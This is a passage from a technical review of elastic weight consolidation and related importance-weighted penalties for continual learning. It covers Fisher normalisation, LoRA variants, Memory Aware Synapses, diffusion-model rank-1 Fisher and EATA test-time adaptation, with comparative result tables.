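The importances of different tasks can differ greatly in size, so online EWC also normalises them. *Progress & Compress* explains that an agent that behaves more deterministically tends to have a larger Fisher, and would get more protection without normalisation. In the one-weight model, confidence instead makes the Fisher smaller. Both can happen, because the large weights that make a network confident can also make its scores more sensitive to weight changes. Normalising removes the difference in size in both cases.

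Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, multiply each task's importances by a constant so that their mean matches the first task's. If the first task's mean is 0.001 and the second's is 0.00001, they multiply the second task's importances by 100. Scaling every mean to 1 instead would have changed the effective λ by several orders of magnitude. However, normalising discards real differences in how much data each task had and how sensitive the network is to it.

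The table gives the storage each scheme needs after T tasks, excluding the network being trained, with an example for a billion weights at four bytes per number.

| Scheme | Numbers per weight | One billion weights, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | 2T | 80 GB |
| Separate penalties with corrected anchors | 2T | 80 GB |
| Separate penalties combined into one quadratic | 2 | 8 GB |
| Huszár's single penalty | 2 | 8 GB |
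| Online EWC | 2 | 8 GB |

The third row is possible because a sum of quadratics is also a quadratic, centred on the importance-weighted average of the anchors. A developer therefore doesn't need to move the anchor to save memory, unless they want to keep the separate terms for revisiting tasks.

### Keeping some interactions between weights

A better approximation of the curvature can improve the penalty in ways that no choice of λ can. Ritter and colleagues achieved this with a Kronecker-factored matrix on a long sequence of digit tasks.

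Rotated EWC, which Xialei Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps the diagonal penalty but rotates each layer's inputs and outputs so that the Fisher becomes closer to diagonal. In the earlier example of two interacting weights, ordinary EWC gives both the same importance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate for the sum and one for the difference, with importances of 10 and 0.1. These coordinates don't interact, so the diagonal penalty is exact.

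Real layers don't become perfectly diagonal, and the extra matrices take space. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the diagonal has 16.8 million entries and the two Kronecker factors have 33.6 million. The sum of two Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so adding tasks requires either another approximation or separate factors for every task.

### EWC with low-rank adapters

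Low-rank adapters reduce the resources needed to train a large model. They leave a weight matrix W unchanged and learn an update AB, where A and B are thin matrices.

The network depends only on the product AB, so measuring importance separately for the entries of A and B can penalize changes that have no effect on the network. For example, if A and B are single numbers a and b, doubling a and halving b leaves the network unchanged, but a penalty on each number would still penalize this change. Zheng and colleagues train A and B but attach the importances to the entries of AB. After each task, they add AB to the main weights and start a new pair.

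They compared the options on the ten CIFAR-100 groups with a pretrained vision transformer, averaging five runs. Stability is the share of each task's peak accuracy that remains at the end. Plasticity is the accuracy on each task just after learning it, relative to that of a model trained on that task alone. All figures except memory are percentages.

| Importance measured on | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
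|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83.0 | 87.6 | 98.9 | 0 GB |
| Full weights, once in advance | 83.9 | 93.2 | 94.7 | 1 GB |
| A and B separately | 86.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 4 GB |
| The product AB | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 6 GB |

Penalising the product protects the old tasks about as well as penalising A and B separately, and it interferes less with new learning.

The next table compares their method, EWC-LoRA, with plain adapters on four datasets. DomainNet has images in six visual styles, ImageNet-R has artistic renderings, and ImageNet-A has photographs that standard models often misclassify. The "best rival" is the strongest of the seven other continual-learning methods tested.

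| Dataset | Plain adapters | EWC-LoRA | Best rival | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 92.8 |
| DomainNet | 69.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 40.0 | 59.9 | 57.6 | 65.0 |

The average gain over plain adapters is about nine points, and more than half of it comes from ImageNet-A. Training time is nearly the same as for plain adapters, but memory use rises from about 18 to 24 GB. On ImageNet-R, the best competing method is nearly six points ahead. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the low-rank space limits learning there. They also warn that the importances become less accurate as the sequence of tasks grows.

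These results used the empirical Fisher, but true labels turned out not to be needed to compute the Fisher. With the exact Fisher, computed on 500 random images, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 88.3%, compared with 87.9% with the empirical Fisher. Each task took about 14 minutes instead of 11. Van de Ven, who had recommended the exact Fisher, co-wrote the paper.

### Language models

Zheng and colleagues also trained language models on five text-classification datasets in three different orders. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for O-LoRA, which gives each task its own adapter and discourages overlap between them. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.1% and O-LoRA 60.0%. They report no plain-adapter score for this test, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the penalty.

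Zhang and colleagues set a much harder test. They taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, 100 small sets of questions and answers in turn, then asked the original questions again without saying which set each came from. One dataset paired random character strings, one had facts about invented things, and one had real questions that the model had failed to answer beforehand. Replay here means training on text that the previous version of the model generated. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

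| Dataset | Plain, just learned | Plain, at the end | Online EWC, just learned | Online EWC, at the end | Replay, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97.4 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| Invented facts | 96.0 | 1.4 | 89.2 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Real questions | 97.9 | 1.3 | 99.0 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

Plain training forgot nearly everything except the last task, since a model that retains only the last of 100 tasks scores about 1%. Online EWC slowed the forgetting but did not prevent it. On the real questions, it still answered 35.7% of those from the last ten tasks correctly, compared with 12.9% for plain training.

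Some of this failure probably comes from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues put the importances on the entries of A and B separately, the version that did worse for Zheng and colleagues. They also used a strength of 1,000 for all three datasets. That seems too strong for the random strings, where EWC made learning unreliable, and perhaps too weak for the real questions, where it didn't hinder learning at all. Better tuning might help, but the scores are so low that it seems unlikely to close the gap on its own.

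A weight penalty was more useful in combination with other methods. The best all-round system averaged 34.9% across the three datasets. It combined replay with a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of its previous version, adapters merged into the main weights after each task, and a weight penalty called Synaptic Intelligence. This penalty has the same quadratic form as EWC but measures each weight's importance during training, by how much the weight's movement reduced the loss. Averaged over all the combinations, adding it raised final scores by about six points on the invented facts and the real questions, and by almost nothing on the random strings.

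After merging, any penalty on A and B can use the wrong importances. The new matrices have the same names and shapes as the old ones, so the code applies each stored importance to the new entry in the same position, even though that entry starts from a fresh value and plays a different role in the network. Zheng and colleagues also merge after every task, but their importances belong to entries of the full weight matrix, which keep the same role after a merge.

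Continued pre-training, in which a language model keeps training on ordinary text from a new field, suits EWC better. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on four billion tokens of medical text, with EWC as one of their baselines. They measured adaptation as the average change in score on two medical question sets, and forgetting as the average drop on five general tests.

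| Method | Adaptation | Forgetting | Medical perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | +0.2 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| EWC | −0.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Replay of general text | −2.6 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Their document selection | +5.5 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

EWC cut forgetting by 60% compared with random documents, but the model adapted somewhat less well. The difference in adaptation was 0.6 points, on question sets whose scores carry uncertainties of two to four points, though Zhao and colleagues call it severe. Measured by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better and was 9.5 before training, EWC kept about nine-tenths of the improvement that random documents gave. The researchers' own method reduced forgetting further and adapted better by using Fisher information to choose the training documents instead of penalising changes to the weights.

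### Whether the test reveals the task

EWC usually scores better on task-incremental tests, where the network is given each input's task and chooses only among that task's classes. In class-incremental tests, the network isn't given the task and must choose among the classes of all the tasks so far. In domain-incremental tests, such as the one with 100 sets of questions, the network isn't given the task either, but the kind of output stays the same throughout.

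The difference follows from what the Fisher measures. Suppose task A has two classes, cat and dog, and the network gives a cat photograph scores of 4 and 1. Training on task B, whose classes are truck and ship, then lowers both scores by 6, to −2 and −5. The probability of cat rather than dog is still 95%, so the predictions that the Fisher-weighted penalty protects haven't changed. A task-incremental test therefore shows no forgetting. But if the truck score for the same photograph is 0 and the ship score is very low, the network labels the cat a truck in a class-incremental test, with a probability of about 88%.

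Task B's training data contains no cats, so training on it doesn't correct this. The penalty can't correct it either, because EWC measured the importances before the network had been trained to tell cats from trucks. Replay does train the network to tell them apart, because it mixes old and new examples.

The evidence mostly fits this account. EWC added about 15 points in van de Ven's CIFAR-10 test, which gave the network the task, but less than two in Li and colleagues' test, where the network had to identify the task. Plain EWC also did badly in Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests, though poor tuning may be part of the reason. These experiments used different networks and data, so they don't isolate the effect of giving the network the task.

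The image results of Zheng and colleagues are an exception: EWC helped a great deal even though the tasks were class-incremental, probably because the model was pretrained. It started with features that already separated many kinds of object. Even without a penalty, it ended at 83% on CIFAR-100, where a network that remembered only the last group could reach at most 10%. When the model needs to change only a little for each new task, a strong penalty can keep the scores for old and new classes roughly comparable.

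## Measuring importance without labels

The exact model Fisher needs no labels, but it takes a backward pass for every class of every input. When that is too slow, or when the network isn't a classifier, a developer can instead get importance weights from unlabelled inputs by sampling a label from the network's own predictions, measuring how far the output moves when a weight changes, or using a loss whose target comes from the input itself.

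### Drawing the label from the model

Estimating the model Fisher with one label per input, drawn from the network's own probabilities, takes a single backward pass per input. The estimate is unbiased because the probability of drawing each class equals its weight in the formula for the model Fisher.

With sampled labels, one pass per batch is enough to estimate importance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) use this in *Sophia*, an optimiser for language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They sample a label for each position in a batch, square the gradient of the average loss and multiply by the batch size. Doing this every ten steps adds about 5% to the average time per step, so computing power is rarely a reason to avoid sampled labels. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proves that the estimate stays unbiased when a batch is split into smaller groups and the gradient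 is squared separately for each group.

Sampling labels from the model's predictions adds noise to the Fisher estimate. *HELENE* (2024) warns that sampling could also cause problems when some labels are far more common than others, as in language models, so it uses the true labels instead. It argues that the estimate then converges to the true curvature as the batch grows. But using true labels gives the empirical Fisher, and a larger batch doesn't remove its bias.

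Sampled labels also have a problem with miscalibration, though a different one. The estimate is still unbiased, but the quantity it estimates reflects the model's false confidence. Suppose a network is 99% confident about two kinds of photograph and is right 99% of the time on one kind but only 80% on the other. In the one-weight model from earlier, each photograph of either kind contributes 0.0099. A calibrated network would be 80% confident about the second kind, and each of those photographs would contribute 0.16, about 16 times as much. Checking the model's calibration requires labels, even though computing the importances does not.

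The importance estimate also depends on the inputs used to compute it. An estimate from daytime photographs is unbiased for such photographs, but it gives no protection to a weight that affects only the predictions for night scenes.

### A language model that learned a second language

Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, used sampled labels to study how training on German or Finnish changes a model already trained on English. The model had two layers and about seven million parameters, and they trained it on 2,490 sentences per language. In a language model the label is the next token, a word or piece of a word, so ordinary text supplies the true labels. Benymon and colleagues instead sampled tokens from the model, which gave them the model Fisher rather than the empirical one. They measured it once, on English validation text, with ten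 samples per batch.

The penalty had little effect. EWC reduced the sum of squared weight changes, each multiplied by the weight's importance, by only about 6%, from 0.000350 to 0.000328 for German and from 0.000371 to 0.000349 for Finnish. In the two transformer layers, the average similarity between the model's old and new representations of a sentence changed by less than 0.001. Each condition had a single training run, and there was no test of how well the model still predicted English.

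Benymon and colleagues didn't log the size of the penalty during training, but we can estimate it roughly from their figures. They used λ = 20, the default in code they had adapted from another study, and left out the usual factor of one half. If their total of 0.000328 is the same sum that appears in the penalty, the penalty ended at about 20 × 0.000328, or 0.007. Guessing evenly among the 8,016 tokens in the vocabulary gives a loss of 9.0, and after 170 training steps the loss was presumably still several units. The penalty was then about a thousandth of the loss, so λ was probably far too small. Benymon and colleagues also consider a weak penalty a possible explanation.

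The scale of their Fisher makes λ hard to interpret. The code divided the squared gradients by the number of samples but not by the number of batches, so doubling the validation text would have roughly doubled the penalty at the same λ. The penalty's strength therefore needs checking even when the labels are sampled correctly.

### Measuring how far the output moves

The second approach drops the loss altogether. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, treat the trained network as a function to preserve and give a weight more importance if changing it moves the output further. For a small change d in the weights, the output on input x changes by approximately

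f(x; θ + d) − f(x; θ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ(x) dᵢ

where gᵢ(x) is the slope of the output with respect to weight i. Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) averages the size of this slope over N inputs:

Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ ‖gᵢ(x)‖

A classifier with 100 classes has 100 outputs, and this version needs a backward pass for each. Aljundi and colleagues therefore recommend a shortcut that replaces the list of outputs with its squared length, a single number:

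Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ | ∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ |

Computing the importances takes one backward pass per input. The penalty on the next task is λ Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)², where Ωᵢ is the importance of weight i summed over the tasks so far, and θ∗ᵢ is its value at the end of the latest one. French and Chater's 2002 noise method also used the slopes of the outputs, but MAS uses real inputs and stores one number per weight.

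The shortcut can miss weights that matter. Suppose a network gives two classes scores of 3 and 3, and increasing some weight raises the first score and lowers the second by the same amount. Changing that weight changes which class scores higher, but a small change leaves the squared length the same, so the weight's importance for this input is zero. This seems to matter little in practice. In two sequences of tasks with three runs each, average forgetting was 0.51 points with the full list of outputs and 0.50 with the squared length.

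Because MAS doesn't use the loss, its importances don't vanish when the network fits its training labels. It also works for networks that don't output probabilities and so have no distribution from which to sample a label.

### Importance from unlabelled test images

Aljundi and colleagues started with AlexNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, and trained it on pairs of tasks from three datasets, one each of indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Each task had its own output layer, and the network was given the task each image came from. They measured importance on the training images, on the test images without their labels, or on both. The table shows averages over four pairs of tasks. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on the first task, in percentage points.

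| Method | Images used for importance | Forgetting | Accuracy on second task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | 9.6 | 55.4 |
| EWC | Training | 1.2 | 53.4 |
| MAS | Training | 0.8 | 53.1 |
| MAS | Test | 0.8 | 53.0 |
| MAS | Both | 0.7 | 53.2 |

Unlabelled test images worked as well as the training images for measuring importance. Forgetting appears to have been measured on the same test images, which would give them a slight advantage, because the penalty was built to preserve the network's output on those images. The difference between MAS and EWC is small, and MAS learned the second task slightly less well. In a sequence of eight tasks, MAS forgot 0.49% on average, the least of the seven methods compared. MAS used λ = 1 throughout, whereas EWC needed a search for λ.

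Another experiment by Aljundi and colleagues shows that the choice of inputs strongly affects what the network keeps. They repeated the eight-task sequence but measured importance on one species of flower, as if the user photographed only that species. The network forgot 2% on that species and 8% on the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when they measured importance on all the data, because more weights were free to change. Two other species gave similar results.

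This helps a camera that will only ever see one kind of scene, but it is a risk for a developer who wants to keep everything the network knows and has only a narrow sample of inputs. The effect isn't always so large. When Aljundi and colleagues split one task's facts at random into two halves, retrieval on the first half scored 0.472 with importances measured on that half and 0.451 with importances measured on the other.

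That test used a network with no softmax, which matches images to facts such as "person eating pizza" by placing both in a shared space. On a sequence of four such tasks, MAS reached an overall retrieval score of 0.29. Synaptic Intelligence, a penalty that measures importance during training, reached 0.25, and plain training reached 0.18. Adding unlabelled test images raised the MAS score to 0.30.

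Aljundi and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it skips the backward pass. It sets the importance of a connection to the average product of the activity at its two ends. This resembles Hebb's rule in neuroscience, under which connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. Forgetting on the pairs of tasks was about 3% with this version, compared with 1% for ordinary MAS.

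### A square root of the Fisher

MAS looks like a rival to EWC, but Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, argues that the two measure nearly the same thing. The argument applies to a version of MAS that takes the predicted probabilities p as the output instead of the scores. The slope of their squared length is

∂‖p‖² / ∂θᵢ = 2 Σ_c p_c ∂p_c/∂θᵢ

If the network is confident, the favoured class dominates this sum. Its term is 2p² times the slope of log p, where p is now that class's probability. Because 2p² is nearly constant for confident predictions, MAS is roughly proportional to the average absolute value of that slope, while the Fisher is the average of its square. If the slopes follow a bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square, so MAS should be roughly proportional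 to the square root of the Fisher.

Benzing compared MAS with the square root of the Fisher weight by weight and found a correlation of about 0.9 on ten shuffled-digit tasks and close to 1 on six CIFAR tasks. The two also performed nearly the same, as the table shows. Benzing computed the exact Fisher, using 1,000 random training images for the digits and 500 for CIFAR.

| Importance | Shuffled digits (%) | Split CIFAR (%) |
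|---|---|---|
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Because of the square root, a weight with 100 times the Fisher importance of another gets only 10 times the penalty under MAS. Benzing knows of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root, and the results in the table don't strongly favor using it or leaving it out. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) describes MAS and Synaptic Intelligence as approximations of the Fisher itself, not its square root.

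Synaptic Intelligence computes the same quantity by accident. It multiplies each weight's movement by the slope of the loss to estimate how much that weight contributed to the improvement, but it takes both numbers from the same mini-batch. If the true slope is g and the batch adds noise σ, a plain gradient step is proportional to g + σ. The product therefore contains (g + σ)², which averages to g² plus the variance of the noise. Benzing found that on the digits the unintended contribution from noise was five to six times as large as the intended one. Removing it lowered accuracy on CIFAR from 74.4% to 72.5%, while keeping only the noise contribution gave 75.1%. Adam divides each step by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, so with Adam the importance is close to that square root. Synaptic Intelligence still needs labels because it measures importance during ordinary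 supervised training.

### Protecting scores that hardly matter

The published code for MAS uses the class scores rather than the probabilities. Benzing found that this version performs just as well, at 97.2% and 73.9%. However, adding 10 to every score changes the importances even though the predictions stay the same.

Liu and Chang raise a related objection to this version, which they call "redundant protection". In the final layer, the importance of a class's weights is proportional to the absolute value of the class's score. A class that the network has firmly ruled out has a large negative score, so its weights get strong protection. The table shows an example with three classes, for a final-layer weight whose input is 1.

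| Class | Score | Probability | MAS on scores | MAS on probabilities | Model Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 99.3% | 12 | 0.013 | 0.0066 |
| Second | 1 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.013 | 0.0066 |
| Third | −8 | 0.00008% | 16 | 0.000002 | 0.0000008 |

MAS on scores protects the third class most. But raising that score from −8 to −5 would increase the class's probability to only about 0.002%, so the protection restricts later learning while preserving almost nothing. The model Fisher gives the third class's weight about 1/8,000 as much importance as the others. MAS on probabilities gives it almost as little, so this objection doesn't apply to the version that Benzing analysed.

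Liu and Chang show the effect in a trained network too. For images of a single CIFAR-100 class, MAS gave high importance to the final-layer weights of that class and of two unrelated classes. Their method, EWC-DR, beat MAS in all 18 class-incremental tests, often by a wide margin. On the ImageNet subset, the gap was 45 points when a large first task was followed by five more, but only nine points with five tasks of equal size. These results don't isolate the cause, because the two methods differ in much more than how they treat negative scores.

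Preserving the scores themselves may even have an advantage. The model Fisher gives no importance to changes that shift all the old scores equally, though the cat-and-truck example showed that such a shift can ruin a class-incremental test. MAS on scores usually penalises it. For scores of 4 and 1, a weight that lowers both by equal amounts has an importance of 10 under MAS and zero under the Fisher. MAS beat plain EWC in 17 of Liu and Chang's 18 tests, but this is poor evidence that penalising such shifts helps, because their EWC penalty was probably far too weak.

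### Image models that learn without labels

Some methods, such as DINO, train image networks without labels. DINO gives two altered copies of a photograph to two networks, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Developers then fine-tune the student for their own tasks.

Ovsianas, Ramapuram and colleagues (2022), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Improves the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Methods under Transfer*, treated this pretraining as task A. The student's output passes through a softmax, so it can be treated as probabilities over categories that the network learned without labels. The teacher supplies the training targets, but they weren't needed to measure importance. Ovsianas and colleagues computed the exact model Fisher from the student's own probabilities on 10,000 ImageNet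 photographs.

The penalty was meant to keep the network from learning shortcuts during fine-tuning. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear in front of water, so a network can score well on average by relying on the background, yet fail on water birds photographed on land. The usual measure is therefore accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with similar biases.

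| Network | Penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 70.5 | 41.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Uniform | 72.4 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | EWC | 75.4 | 43.2 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 62.6 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Uniform | 39.8 | 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | EWC | 60.9 | 41.9 |

With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, EWC added about five points on Waterbirds (more than four standard errors) and two on CelebA (a little under two standard errors). With ResNet-50, an older kind of network, EWC did worse than no penalty on Waterbirds. The benefit depends on the network, though EWC beat the uniform penalty in all four comparisons.

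In a separate test, Ovsianas and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-10, then reattached its old ImageNet output layer to measure how much ImageNet accuracy it had kept. A strong enough uniform penalty preserved the full 77%, while EWC preserved only about 73%, however large they made λ. Many weights in the first attention layer had importances around 10⁻³⁰, and some had importances of exactly zero, so no realistic λ could keep them from changing. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had also found, in 2017, that EWC can be overconfident that a weight is unimportant.

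The remedy was to mix in a little of the uniform penalty:

F_α = (1 − α)F + αF̄

where F̄ is the average importance. With α = 0.001, every weight gets at least a thousandth of the average. This gave a better balance between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than either penalty alone. But on Waterbirds it reduced the transformer's score from 75.4% to 71.0%, almost back to where it was without a penalty, so the mixture isn't a safe default.

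The abstract announces the public release of the Fisher matrices, but the link in the paper is a placeholder. Releasing importances along with a model would let anyone fine-tune with EWC without access to the pretraining images.

### Predicting the noise in an image

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, the code adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise. The target is therefore known exactly, and no person has to label anything. (Many diffusion models do take a class name as an input, so that users can ask for a particular kind of picture.)

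*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* computes importance from the gradients of this loss. It argues that a single direction can replace the whole Fisher matrix. When a picture is nearly all noise, the best prediction is close to a rescaled copy of the input, whatever the picture shows. Any remaining error in the network is then much the same for every picture, and the gradients lie along nearly the same line. Let μ be the average gradient and d the change in the weights. The penalty is

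(λ/2) c (μᵀd)²

where c sets the scale. It needs the same storage as the diagonal, one number per weight plus the anchor. In the earlier example where task A was sensitive mainly to the sum of two weights, μ would point along (1, 1), and the weights could change freely as long as their sum stayed the same.

The paper tests this on a digit model small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the curvature along the most sensitive direction, was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the others. Keeping only the diagonal gave a relative error close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the whole matrix with zeros.

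This shortcut works only because real training stops short of an exact minimum of the loss, where the average gradient is zero and μ has no direction. It would also fail with targets sampled from the model, because those make the average gradient zero by design.

The main experiments trained image generators on groups of classes in sequence. The table shows results for two datasets. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones, and forgetting is the rise in a task's FID after the generator has learned that task. Distillation trains the new network to match the old one's noise predictions on images the old one generated, and it also requires no new labels.

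| Method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 forgetting | ImageNet FID | ImageNet forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 128.6 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 120.0 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Distillation | 61.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation + diagonal EWC | 72.6 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation + rank-1 EWC | 50.5 | 7.4 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| All classes together | 23.3 | none | 11.7 | none |

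Neither penalty works well alone. Combined with distillation, the rank-1 penalty improves both measures on both datasets, while the diagonal penalty makes the images worse. Part of this difference may come from tuning, because the paper gives a single λ of 15,000 and the two penalties may have different scales. With three runs per method, the ImageNet forgetting figures are also uncertain, by about 13 points for distillation alone and 5 for distillation with the rank-1 penalty.

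### Choosing between them

The table compares the methods for N unlabelled inputs.

| Method | What it protects | Backward passes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled label | Predicted probabilities | N, or one per batch | The probabilities are well calibrated |
| MAS on scores | The overall size of the scores | N | Large scores are worth keeping, even negative ones |
| Fisher of a self-supervised student | The student's probabilities | N for each output, or N with sampling | Later tasks need the features behind those outputs |
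| Rank-1 denoising Fisher | Denoising loss along one direction | About 2N | Gradients line up and their average isn't zero |

All of them also assume that the inputs resemble the data worth protecting.

For a classifier or language model, sampling labels from the model's own predictions is the natural choice. It estimates the quantity in EWC's derivation, and it is the only one of these methods where squaring the gradient of a whole batch gives the right answer on average. MAS averages the absolute value of each input's gradient, so computing one gradient for a whole batch would let gradients of opposite sign cancel. Unlike sampling, though, MAS works when the output isn't a set of probabilities. For a diffusion model, the evidence favours the rank-1 penalty, but only when combined with distillation.

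MAS has also been used in models that adapt after deployment. *SPARNet* (Meng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures MAS importances once, on 2,000 of the original images, and keeps them fixed while the model updates itself on unlabelled inputs.

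## Protecting a model that adapts to unlabelled inputs

Niu and colleagues presented EATA (efficient anti-forgetting test-time adaptation) at ICML in 2022. EATA minimises entropy, as *Tent* does, but it skips inputs that are unlikely to help and uses a Fisher-weighted EWC penalty to keep the model near its original weights.

### What Tent updates

Tent works through the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer handles each channel of its input separately. It subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale a and shift b:

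x′ = a(x − μ)/σ + b

A trained network's batch normalisation normally uses μ and σ estimated from the training data. Tent instead computes them from each incoming batch. It then takes one gradient step on a and b to lower the average entropy of the batch's predictions, and leaves every other weight unchanged. By default the model makes its predictions before that step, so each update affects predictions only from the next batch onward.

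The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. In ResNet-50, the network in most of EATA's tests, they account for about 53,000 of the 25.6 million parameters. Wang and colleagues chose to adapt them because the weights are the only remaining record of the training data, and changing all the weights could make the model diverge from what it had learned. *MixTTA* (2026) builds on the same approach.

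Entropy is a risky loss because it doesn't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. The easiest way to lower it for a single image is to give all the probability to whichever class already has the most. Tent averages entropy over a batch, so each update has to suit many images at once, but a network that assigned every image to the same class with certainty would still have an entropy of zero.

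### Choosing which images to learn from

EATA multiplies each image's entropy E by a weight S, which is zero for images it skips. It skips any image whose entropy is not below E₀ = 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. This threshold is 2.76 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.92 for CIFAR-10. Niu and colleagues added it after finding that adapting on the most uncertain images could make the model worse. Images below the threshold get a weight of exp(E₀ − E), so on ImageNet a fully confident prediction has about 16 times the weight of one at the threshold. Several later methods adopted the entropy filter, according to Liang and colleagues.

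EATA also skips redundant images. It keeps a running average of its predictions on the images it has learned from, and learns from a new image only if the cosine similarity between its prediction for that image and the average is below a threshold ε. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for lists with no overlap.) Niu and colleagues set ε to 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

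These values differ because the minimum similarity depends on the number of classes, C. If past predictions were spread evenly over the classes, a fully confident prediction would have a similarity of 1/√C to their average, and a less confident one would have a higher similarity. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, so confident predictions pass a threshold of 0.05. With ten classes the minimum is 0.32, so the same threshold would reject every prediction.

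This probably explains a discouraging result in Guha Majumdar and Saha's *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026). They tested their own version of EATA on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. EATA raised average accuracy by 12.25 points, compared with 12.17 for recomputing μ and σ alone and 13.29 for Tent. They conclude that the filter can leave EATA with almost no effective adaptation. That seems right for their code, but they used the ImageNet threshold of 0.05, which would have blocked nearly every image after the first batch. The result is therefore weak evidence about how EATA performs with suitable settings.

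The filter also saves computation. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, EATA needed about half as many backward passes as Tent. The time saving was smaller (102 seconds for 50,000 images, against 113 for Tent) because the code runs the selected images through the network a second time.

### The penalty and its settings

With the penalty included, EATA minimises

S(x) E(x; θ) + β Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θ°ᵢ)²

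The sum covers only the scales and shifts. θ°ᵢ is a parameter's value in the original model, ωᵢ is its importance, and β is the penalty strength. The penalty omits EWC's usual factor of one half, so β = 2,000 here corresponds to λ = 4,000 in the EWC formula. The anchor stays at the original model however many kinds of corruption follow, so there is no need to decide where to anchor a third task.

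Niu and colleagues used β = 2,000 with a learning rate of 0.00025 on ImageNet, and β = 1 with a learning rate of 0.005 on CIFAR-10. They chose β to give the two parts of the objective a similar magnitude. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty stays stable while the learning rate times βωᵢ is below 1, so the importance ωᵢ must be below 2 with the ImageNet settings and below 200 with the CIFAR-10 settings. Using β = 2,000 on CIFAR-10 without changing the learning rate would lower the limit to 0.1.

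The importances come from unlabelled in-distribution inputs, 2,000 of them in the main experiments. For each input x, the original model's most probable class, ŷ, serves as a hard pseudo-label. (A soft one would keep the whole list of probabilities.) EATA then averages the squared slopes over the Q inputs:

ωᵢ = (1/Q) Σₓ (∂ log p(ŷ | x, θ°) / ∂θᵢ)²

This takes one forward and one backward pass per input. EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation starts, and reuses them for every kind of corruption. Entropy minimisation later makes the model more confident, but this can't distort the importances because they were computed from the original model.

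Protecting so few parameters takes very little memory. Niu and colleagues measured 9.8 MB of extra GPU memory, compared with the 5,675 MB that Tent uses with batches of 64. The anchor and importances themselves need less than half a megabyte.

### What the most probable label leaves out

Niu and colleagues used pseudo-labels because computing the Fisher information typically involves labelled data. *FIESTA* (2025), which uses the same estimator to choose which weights to update, gives the same reason. But the model Fisher needs no true labels, and always taking the most probable class as the label gives a different quantity, the pseudo-label Fisher.

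In the one-weight, two-class model from earlier, let p be the probability of the more likely class. The pseudo-label Fisher is (1 − p)², and the model Fisher is p(1 − p).

| Probability of the likelier class | Pseudo-label Fisher | Model Fisher | Model Fisher ÷ pseudo-label Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

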